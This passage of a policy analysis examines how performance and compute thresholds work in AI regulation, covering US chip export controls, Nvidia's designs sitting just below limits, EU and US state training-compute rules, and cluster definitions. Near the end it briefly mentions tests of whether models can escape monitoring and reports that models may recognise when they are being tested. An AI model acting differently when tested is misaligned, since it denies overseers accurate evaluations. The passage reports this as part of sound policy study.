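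Other states would have had little to dispute if the Soviet Union had only filed a voluntary report of totals. It could have entered 20,694 tanks instead of 21,627, and nothing in the report would have shown that it had left out 933 tanks held by the navy.

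## What happened when AI chips were regulated by performance thresholds?

No international agreement yet requires states to declare their AI chips, so the best evidence of how a technical threshold works in this field comes from American export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China chips above certain performance limits, and for the first three years its default was to refuse. Companies could sell a chip just under the limit but not, in practice, a slightly better one, which gave chip designers as strong a reason to design to the threshold as naval architects had in the 1920s. Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market for AI chips, was the company most affected.

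### The rule of October 2022

The first limits appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. A chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions at once:

- a processing score of at least 4,800
- links that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips

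The score, which later rules call total processing performance (TPP), is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score either way. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

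Officials seem to have set both thresholds with one product in mind: the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2020. It did 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a TPP of 4,992, and its links to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Its successor, the H100, had a TPP of about 15,800 and links that ran at 900 gigabytes a second. Link speed mattered because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips idle.

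The rule's weakness was that a chip failing either condition was exempt from the licence requirement, however far it exceeded the other. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second and its processing unchanged. The H800 was an H100 modified in the same way. The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, yet Nvidia could lawfully sell it to China without a licence. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" faster links, so Nvidia had to make the change permanent.

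Slower links between chips inconvenienced buyers, but good engineers could work around them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them. By October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

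The first rule also had a lower tier, which covered chips that met either of two thresholds rather than both. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* lists these as 8 trillion operations a second and links of 150 gigabytes a second. The A800 and H800 easily qualified, but the tier required licences only for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. The drafters evidently knew how to write an either-or test, but they used it where little trade was at stake.

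### Density in place of link speed

The 2023 rule dropped link speed as a criterion. The National Law Review explains that a chip now needed a licence if it exceeded a limit on either total processing performance (TPP) or "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon made with modern transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon.

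The bureau added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The full rule for data-centre chips had two levels of control:

| TPP | Performance density | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | strict |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | strict |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | lighter |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | lighter |

Under the lighter control, a seller could ship to China without a full licence if it notified the bureau first and the bureau raised no objection within 25 days. A data-centre chip outside all four rows needed neither a licence nor a notification.

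The density limit made it harder to avoid controls by splitting a chip into smaller ones, but did not prevent it. Nvidia's A100 had an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia had cut the design into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664 and the same density, so each would still have been under strict control. If it had cut the design into four, each would have had a TPP of 1,248 and escaped control altogether. However, a buyer who joins four small chips needs more wiring, packaging and power than one who buys a single large chip.

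### The H20 and its neighbours

Details of three new Nvidia chips for China became public within weeks. By widely reported specifications, each fell just below a different line.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Density | Limit it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 119.5 trillion | 1,912 | 3.1 | density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 96.5 trillion | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

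The H20, the most powerful of the three, came within 1.4 per cent of the threshold. It used the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off. This lowered both total performance and performance density, because the chip's area stayed the same. A density limit works well against small, efficient chips but does little to restrain a maker willing to leave much of a large chip unused.

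The rule did not limit memory or link speed, so Nvidia had no reason to hold back on either. The H20 could read its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, against 3,350 for the H100, and had 96 gigabytes of memory against 80. Its links ran at 900 gigabytes a second, as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's. When the bureau dropped the link test, it closed the gap that Nvidia had used by slowing the H800's links, but it also let Nvidia restore full link speed in the H20.

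### Why memory matters for running a model

The rule worked roughly as intended for training. Training a model means processing huge amounts of text in parallel, and arithmetic usually limits the speed. The H20 did arithmetic at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, so a buyer would need nearly seven H20s to replace one H100.

Running a finished model, by contrast, can be limited by how fast the chip reads memory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. A model of 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most 4,000 ÷ 70, or about 57, tokens a second for one user. The H100 can write about 48. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so at these speeds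 the H20 uses under 3 per cent of its arithmetic capacity, and the H100 uses an even smaller share.

The H20's advantage shrinks as users are added, because a chip can read the parameters once and use them for everybody. On the same assumptions, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. With several hundred users, the H100 would be nearly seven times as fast if there were enough memory to serve them all. This calculation leaves out the memory each conversation needs, which favours the H20, and the processing of long prompts, which favours the H100. It still shows that a chip with 15 per cent of the H100's TPP could equal or beat it at a commercially important task.

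The bureau's 2023 rule justified the controls by citing China's "development and deployment" of AI models with military uses, so its concerns included running models as well as training them. Training and running models also overlap more than they used to. Developers now train many models by having them attempt problems repeatedly and rewarding the good attempts, so a large part of that training consists of running the model.

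### A gaming card with its own number

The 2023 rule excluded chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP was below 4,800. Officials wanted to spare ordinary graphics cards, which gamers buy in large numbers. But Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300, so the exclusion did not cover it.

Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, a version for China with about 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700. Its density was between 7 and 8, which would have put it under strict control as a data-centre chip. Whether the same silicon was restricted therefore depended on how the company designed and sold the product around it. A buyer can put gaming cards in a server, although they have less memory than data-centre chips and lack their fast links. The exclusion for non-data-centre chips resembles the CFE Treaty's exceptions for weapons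 with a particular owner or purpose, and has the same drawback that the purpose can change after the sale.

Such cards were still important in late 2026. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) describes "compliant cards" and rentals abroad as China's two routes to Nvidia's computing power, and reports that both were running short.

### From the H20 to the H200

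In April 2025, about 17 months after the H20's specifications became public, the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. The requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (the speed at which it reads memory), its link speed or a combination of the two. These were the H20's two strong points. Officials had used link speed as a criterion before, but memory bandwidth was new. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold chips and materials.

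Nvidia adjusted its gaming cards too. Press reports put the new limit on memory bandwidth at 1,400 gigabytes a second, and that August Nvidia released a revised Chinese version of the RTX 5090, the 4090's successor, with a bandwidth of 1,344. Adding a second measure makes the permitted product worse in a second respect, although makers can still design to the threshold.

Three months after imposing the licence requirement on the H20, the government reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments to China, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, an H100 with faster memory, in exchange for 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to JD Supra.

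The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put this into a rule in January 2026. The rule moved licence applications for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review for chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's.

A chip must be low on both measures to qualify for the easier review. In 2022, controls applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so a chip could easily escape them by staying within one. The later rule is hard to exploit because it uses the two limits to define which chips might be allowed, not which are restricted.

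The MI325X does about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 20,900. That is within half a per cent of the limit, closer than the H20 was to 2,400. But AMD did not design the chip to fit the limit, since it was on sale more than a year before the rule existed. Officials set the limit just above the chip's TPP. Bunching shows that a product and a limit are connected, but we need the dates to tell which came first.

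A tariff from the same month goes further in this direction. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* reports that it applies to imported chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth within a set range. The TPP range is so narrow that using it is almost the same as naming the H200.

### Late 2026

The first H200s did not reach China until August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each had American permission for up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. On 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026).

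Earlier in the year, Nvidia was still designing for the Chinese market. Two employees cited in Liu's *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* said the company would begin shipping small batches of a chip tailored to Chinese customers by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether Nvidia still intends to do so.

The government had meanwhile turned from regulating the chips to regulating who uses them. A Chinese company that could not import an H200 could rent one in Malaysia, and no limit on the chip's performance would have prevented that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The bureau's press release,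 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as preventing circumvention through remote computing.

The rule also defines "significant" by a number, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives as a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H200s. This total doesn't include memory bandwidth. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that shops and social media companies show their customers. The exemption depends on what the chips are doing, which an operator can change with new software.

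### Lawful compliance or a bad measure?

Nvidia's defenders can argue that there was nothing to evade, because the government published a limit and the company sold products that met it, as the law allowed. They can add that a limit with nothing for sale beneath it would be a ban, which the government had chosen not to impose. The 2023 rule partly supports this. In it, the bureau said it had tried in 2022 not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade", and the rule created a notification procedure for chips of middling power, so officials had considered what to allow. By 2026 they were open about this. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, who argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology.

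The opposite reading is that the limits measured the wrong things. The best evidence for this is the bureau's own statement that one purpose of its 2023 rule was "to prevent technical workarounds". If the bureau had meant to permit the A800 and H800, it probably would not have banned them a year later for being nearly as good as the original chips. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit, she would control it the next day.

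The H800 looks like a mistake in the rule, and the H200 looks like a deliberate concession. The H20 is harder to classify. It was poor at training, which the 2023 limits were meant to restrict, and the government left it on sale for more than a year despite Raimondo's warning. Officials must have known about its memory by 2024, so by then they were at least tolerating the gap, much as governments tolerate the UN Register's omission of refuelling aircraft.

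Nvidia did not have to misstate anything in either case. The specifications that made the H20 attractive were circulating before the chip went on sale, and anyone could have checked them against the rule to see what it left out. Smuggling is a separate problem that no definition would solve.

### What a declaration could learn from this

Nvidia disabled most of the H100's arithmetic because it would otherwise have lost the Chinese market. A state that only has to report its chips has much less to gain from reducing their performance. It might do so if the same agreement capped computing power, or if other governments used its figures to decide what to sell it. The second case resembles Russia's complaint about the UN Register and arms embargoes.

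The measurement problem does carry over to declarations, because it arises even when nobody is trying to avoid the limit. Suppose a state owns 100,000 H20s. If a declaration covered only chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, the state would report none of them. If it asked for the state's total TPP with no minimum per chip, the H20s would count as about 15,000 H100s. But together the H20s can read memory as fast as 119,000 H100s, so for some ways of running models the total would understate the fleet's capacity by a factor of eight.

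A declaration can deal with this more easily than an export rule. An export rule requires a decision on each sale, so officials must combine several properties into a single cutoff. States could instead declare the number of chips of each type, with each type's processing performance, memory bandwidth and link speed, and leave readers to weigh them. The lower tier of the 2022 American controls, which applied if a chip met either of two modest limits, is closer to what a declaration needs than the main rule was.

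A declaration would also have less reliable figures to work with. The 2022 rule takes a chip's performance to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. This works for a company that wants to impress customers, but a state that designs chips for its own use may not publish any figures. Even honest manufacturers can calculate performance differently. After the first rule, exporters told the bureau that there were several ways to do the calculation, and the bureau rewrote the technical notes. But for advanced chips from designers it has not approved, the United States now requires the factory to presume that the strictest control applies unless it can show otherwise, as Morrison Foerster explain.

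Export controls also apply when chips are sold or moved, whereas a declaration would cover the chips a state holds, which the ByteDance and Tencent chips show is hard to define. If each government declared the chips on its own territory, most of the two companies' H200s would appear in another country's declaration. If each declared the chips its companies owned, a rented chip would appear in the declaration of the owner's country, not the renter's.

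The United States could revise its limits quickly because, unlike the UN Register's expert groups, it needed nobody else's consent. It changed them in 2023, 2025 and 2026, both tightening and loosening them. A fixed limit on chips would become outdated faster than one on guns, because chips improve while mortars stay the same size. In 2020 only the best data-centre chips reached a TPP of 4,800, but two years later that was within reach of a gaming card. The bureau excluded gaming cards partly to keep its limits from covering more and more of them. Members of a treaty with a fixed limit per chip would have to keep raising the limit or accept longer and longer returns full of ordinary computers.

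## What can a training-compute or model-size threshold miss?

Unlike the chip rules, laws on AI models count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, however fast the chips performed them. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models or developers have special duties. No treaty yet requires states to declare their large models, but the drafters of an AI declaration would probably start from one of these thresholds.

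### The lines in law

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like the language models behind chatbots) carries "systemic risk" if it is above the threshold. The company that provides the model must evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

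A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it does match them. A much lower threshold of 10²³ operations helps determine whether a model is general-purpose.

California's threshold is ten times the EU's main one. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

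New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely follows the California law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original text was narrower. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that, to be covered, a model had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. The amended version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, dropped the cost test for models.

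The EU also amended the AI Act in May 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, describes the change mainly as a postponement of rules for high-risk AI systems. The amendment seems to have left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged.

### What goes into the total

A provider can estimate training compute in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The other works from the model itself. For an ordinary large language model, the total is roughly:

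6 × parameters × training tokens

In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens of text takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

The harder question is which operations belong to the model. As a general rule, the EU guidelines include everything that contributed to its capabilities, but they make several exceptions:

| Counts | Need not count |
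|---|---|
| The main training run and all later training by the same provider | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one |
| Generating private synthetic data, including what the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights (learned parameters) go into this one | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
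| | Evaluations, failed experiments and exploratory research |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model generates for training. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever the bit length of the numbers. The American chip measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's operations per second by their bit length. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can train in about half the time, but its declared total under the guidelines stays the same.

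Estimates of training compute may be off by 30 per cent, so a provider could honestly report 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations for a model that took 10²⁵. Similarly, a shipyard could finish a cruiser slightly over its planned weight without anyone lying.

SB 53's shorter definition counts computing from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data), reinforcement learning or other material modification. It doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), so developers have to work out for themselves whether any of that computing counts. New York's original bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own computing cost more than $5 million. New York appears to have dropped that clause, the only one in these laws written for distillation, when it adopted California's coverage.

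### Changing another developer's model

Many companies start from a model that someone else has trained and released. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies such a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a proportion because the same modification takes more compute on a bigger model, and it admits that few modifications reach a third today.

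Whether anyone must notify the Commission can therefore depend on who does the extra training. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's line, and later adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the company must notify the Commission. If a different company does the same extra training, it is not normally a new provider, because it has used less than a third of the original compute. The first company's total is still below the line, so apparently nobody has to notify the Commission, although the finished model is identical. The Soviet Union tried to change a count in a similar way when it transferred three army divisions to the navy.

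The allowance also grows with the compute used to train the original model. If that model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, another company could add almost 3 × 10²⁵ and stay under the one-third limit, even though that is almost three times the threshold for a new model. The Commission would at least already know about the original model. The guidelines call the one-third test "indicative", so the Commission could still treat a smaller modification as significant.

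California sets a higher threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself, so almost anyone who adapts another developer's model is exempt. New York's law presumably does the same, since its final version follows California's.

### A fixed line and improving algorithms

Even without these gaps, a fixed threshold misses more capability every year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer training operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the gain at about sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several other estimates of roughly three- or fourfold a year. The table shows how many operations it would take to match a model that originally needed 10²⁶.

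| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Fourfold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the sixfold rate, a model below the European threshold could match the capability of one at the American threshold after about 15 months. At the threefold rate, this would take about 25 months. By the third year the two estimates differ by a factor of eight, which is too far apart to forecast exactly when a particular ability will drop below a threshold. Some of the measured gain may also come from training small models on the outputs of large ones, which someone has to build first.

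This drift is not evidence of evasion. Even a developer unaware of the law will adopt more efficient methods to build better models, and will then need fewer operations for the same result. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware lets more companies train with 10²⁵ operations, including some whose models are unremarkable. The same threshold can therefore cover too many weak models and miss too many strong ones.

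By late 2026, a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would have missed some frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. He added that outsiders' estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

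The word "most" allows for exceptions, so the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations, as one commenter pointed out in a discussion that backslashN (2026) started in *backslashN's Shortform*. A single model over that threshold would make Anthropic a frontier developer in California, but the duties tied to individual frontier models would not apply to models below it. backslashN worried that if frontier models need so little computing, dangerous ones could soon be trained on clusters too small for a treaty to monitor.

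Lawmakers had some reason to expect otherwise. According to a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick, which Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog in March 2025, Anthropic told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Someone who heard that could reasonably have expected the next generation to cross the threshold.

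According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's article, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using 10²⁶ operations in one run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. He still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

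The EU's counting rules exclude exploratory research. The guidelines leave out computing that helps a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". A company could therefore use far more computing to find a better training method than it uses for the final run, and declare only the final run. It is also unclear how the exclusion applies when an AI system designs the experiments and learns the lessons.

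### Distillation, further training and longer thinking

Distillation can produce a capable model with a small compute total. Suppose a developer has a large model that took 10²⁶ operations to train and uses 200 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, generating a trillion tokens with it takes 4 × 10²³ operations. Training a smaller model with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including that output, takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. The smaller model's declared total under the EU rules is 2.2 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ threshold. That total excludes the 10²⁶ operations used to train the large model. If the developer made the synthetic text public, the total would also exclude the 4 × 10²³ operations used to generate that text.

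The large model would ordinarily be subject to the rules itself, but the AI Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer that kept the large model for research and sold only the small one might therefore have no model that legally counts as above the threshold. The Commission could still designate the small one if it were capable enough.

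An AI declaration that covered only released models could leave out a developer's strongest model. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models in late 2026, and that the latest scored 186.3 on the company's internal capability index, against 179.4 for its best public model.

Further training can also add a great deal to a model whose first stage is finished. That first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text, and developers measure the result as "loss", where lower is better. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good answers. The figures 机器之心 reproduces for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, show how much the second stage can do:

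| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but was weaker than o1. A register based only on pretraining would have ranked these models wrongly. The EU and California rules avoid this mistake by also counting later training done by the original developer. The rules are weaker when another company downloads a finished model and does the later training itself.

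Neither law counts the computation used to run a model after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a longer chain of reasoning, or tries many answers and picks the best. Going from 1,000 tokens per question to 100,000 takes a hundred times as many operations and adds nothing to the training total. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, training takes about as much computation as generating 45 trillion tokens. A government with enough chips could get much more out of a model below the threshold than its training compute suggests.

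A developer could also stay under a threshold by keeping several models separate, just as a chipmaker could by dividing one restricted chip into four. Four specialist models trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations each use 3.2 × 10²⁵ in total, but if the service only routes each question to the right specialist, each model's compute is apparently counted separately and falls below the EU's threshold.

### Is anyone aiming for the line?

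If developers were designing to the threshold, their models should bunch just below it, as the heavy cruisers of the 1920s did at 10,000 tons. Anthropic's figures don't fit that pattern. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that many of the company's models had used far less than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Anthropic has also recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's statement. McCandlish expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation.

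It is unclear whether other developers' models bunch just below the threshold. Most developers keep their training compute secret, and if outsiders overestimated Anthropic's, they could easily be wrong about others'. Bunching can be detected only if the figures are accurate to within a few per cent, but the EU accepts errors of up to 30 per cent.

The incentive to stay under the threshold is also weaker than it was for Japan's navy or for Nvidia. A developer whose model crosses it faces tests and paperwork but may still build and sell the model. Most companies would probably accept the paperwork if another 10²⁵ operations gave them a clearly better model. A treaty that capped model size would strengthen the incentive.

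### Which parameters?

A model-size threshold misses how long a model trained. Parameters look easier to count than operations, because anyone with a copy of the model can count them, and the AI Act treats having at least a billion parameters as a sign of generality. But of the eight small models listed in the Commission's guidelines, two fall above either the billion-parameter mark or 10²³ training operations, but not both. One has 3.8 billion parameters but used fewer than 10²³ operations, while the other has only 600 million parameters but used more than 10²³ because it trained on 36 trillion tokens.

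A more serious ambiguity arises with mixture-of-experts models. In a "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into smaller parts called experts, and a routing mechanism sends each token to a few of them. The model's size can therefore mean either its total parameters, which include all the experts, or its active parameters, which are the ones used for any one token.

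In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model of this kind, which anyone can download. It has about 1 trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion are active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. If a register asked for models above 100 billion parameters, Kimi K2 would have about ten times the threshold in total parameters but less than a third of it in active parameters.

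The choice can affect a compute threshold as well:

| Parameters used | Training compute | EU line of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion active | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | below |
| 1 trillion total | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | above |

The first row gives the correct compute figure, because experts do no arithmetic on tokens that aren't routed to them. The Commission offers its formula only for "some dense" models, but the formula uses the total number of parameters. A ministry that missed this qualification and applied the formula to Kimi K2 would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 31 and place it just below the American threshold.

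The total parameter count indicates roughly how much memory a government needs to run the model, and the active parameter count indicates how much arithmetic each token takes. If a declaration required only the number of "parameters", one government could truthfully report 32 billion and another 1 trillion for the same model.

### The case for a cheap filter

The Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability but chose it as the most suitable approach at present. Training compute is a single number that reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data, and a provider can work it out without running a test. Small companies can usually tell at once that they are far below the threshold.

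Developers also know a model's training compute in advance, before anyone can measure its abilities. They have to reserve the chips before a large training run, so the EU can require them to estimate the total compute before they start and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will cross the threshold.

A declared training-compute total is easier to check than most facts about a model, because chips can perform only so many operations in a given time. By the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100, 10,000 of these chips running at half their peak speed would need about 23 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and nearly eight months to perform 10²⁶. An inspector who knew how many chips a company had, and for how long, could therefore rule out some false declarations without seeing the model.

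These advantages matter most if the threshold only decides who gets a closer look. It then makes sense to set the line low, because a harmless model above it creates some paperwork for its developer, while a dangerous model below it gets no scrutiny. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would do this, but the benefit is temporary. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering a line tenfold offsets about 15 months of improvement.

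### Money or capability instead

California and New York already combine compute with revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how New York replaced its compute-based test for a "large" developer with one based on revenue. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) gives the threshold as $500 million. Revenue is easy to check, and using it spares small firms. But revenue describes the company, not the model, so a new firm with rich investors and few customers could build a very capable model and avoid the heavier duties. A government laboratory has no revenue, so the test is useless for declarations by states.

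New York's abandoned cost test would have had a different weakness, because a fall in rental prices could have exempted a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations. A model had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in cost. On the same assumptions as before, 10²⁶ operations take about 56 million hours of H100 time, which costs more than $100 million only if an hour costs more than $1.78.

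These laws are meant to regulate models by their capability, and the AI Act is explicit about this. Its basic test is whether a model matches or exceeds "the most advanced models", and the 10²⁵ threshold only creates a presumption that it does. Choosing a measure of capability is difficult. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could monitor their models well enough. One advantage of loss is that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

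Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not register reinforcement learning, as the OpenAI figures above show, and developers could make it look worse with little sacrifice. 机器之心's account gives examples such as changing how training winds down, which can raise the loss without hurting the finished product. Customers do not pay for pretraining loss, just as buyers of the H20 did not much mind losing arithmetic performance they weren't going to use. By contrast, a developer that wanted a low score on a broad set of capability tests would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results.

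Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, including a general capability index, tests of whether the model can escape monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together these describe what governments worry about better than any count of operations, but they take much more work. Scores depend on the tools and settings the testers use. Anthropic, for example, compared its own models in their best internal configuration with OpenAI's models in their public one. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and Anthropic found the strongest signs of this in the largest of four recent models it compared.

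Outside testers would need access to the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to host independent evaluators and give them access similar to their own staff's. A government would be much less likely to accept foreign evaluators for a model its armed forces use, and if the government ran the tests itself, other states would have to trust both the test and the score.

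## What can a definition of a computing cluster leave out?

A computing cluster is a set of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one task. Clusters are easier to find than models, because a large one fills several buildings and draws as much power as a city. The drafters of an AI declaration might well start with clusters for that reason. They would have to decide how many chips make a cluster, how close together the chips must be and who has to report them.

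### Two definitions

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies and other organisations to report the location and total computing power of any "large-scale computing cluster". The order's provisional definition set three conditions, and a cluster had to meet all of them (Code of Federal Regulations, *EO 14110*). The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that raised the required link speed and dropped the words "single datacenter" (Federal Register, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule.

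The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI, has proposed a much stricter definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban large training runs and put every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips under international monitoring.

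| | US order, 2023 | US proposed rule, 2024 | MIRI draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | one data centre | no condition | no condition |
| Connection | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s | same place, over 25 Gbit/s, or shared work |
| Speed | 10²⁰ operations a second | more than 10²⁰ | more than 16 H100s |
| Memory | no test | no test | more than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes) |

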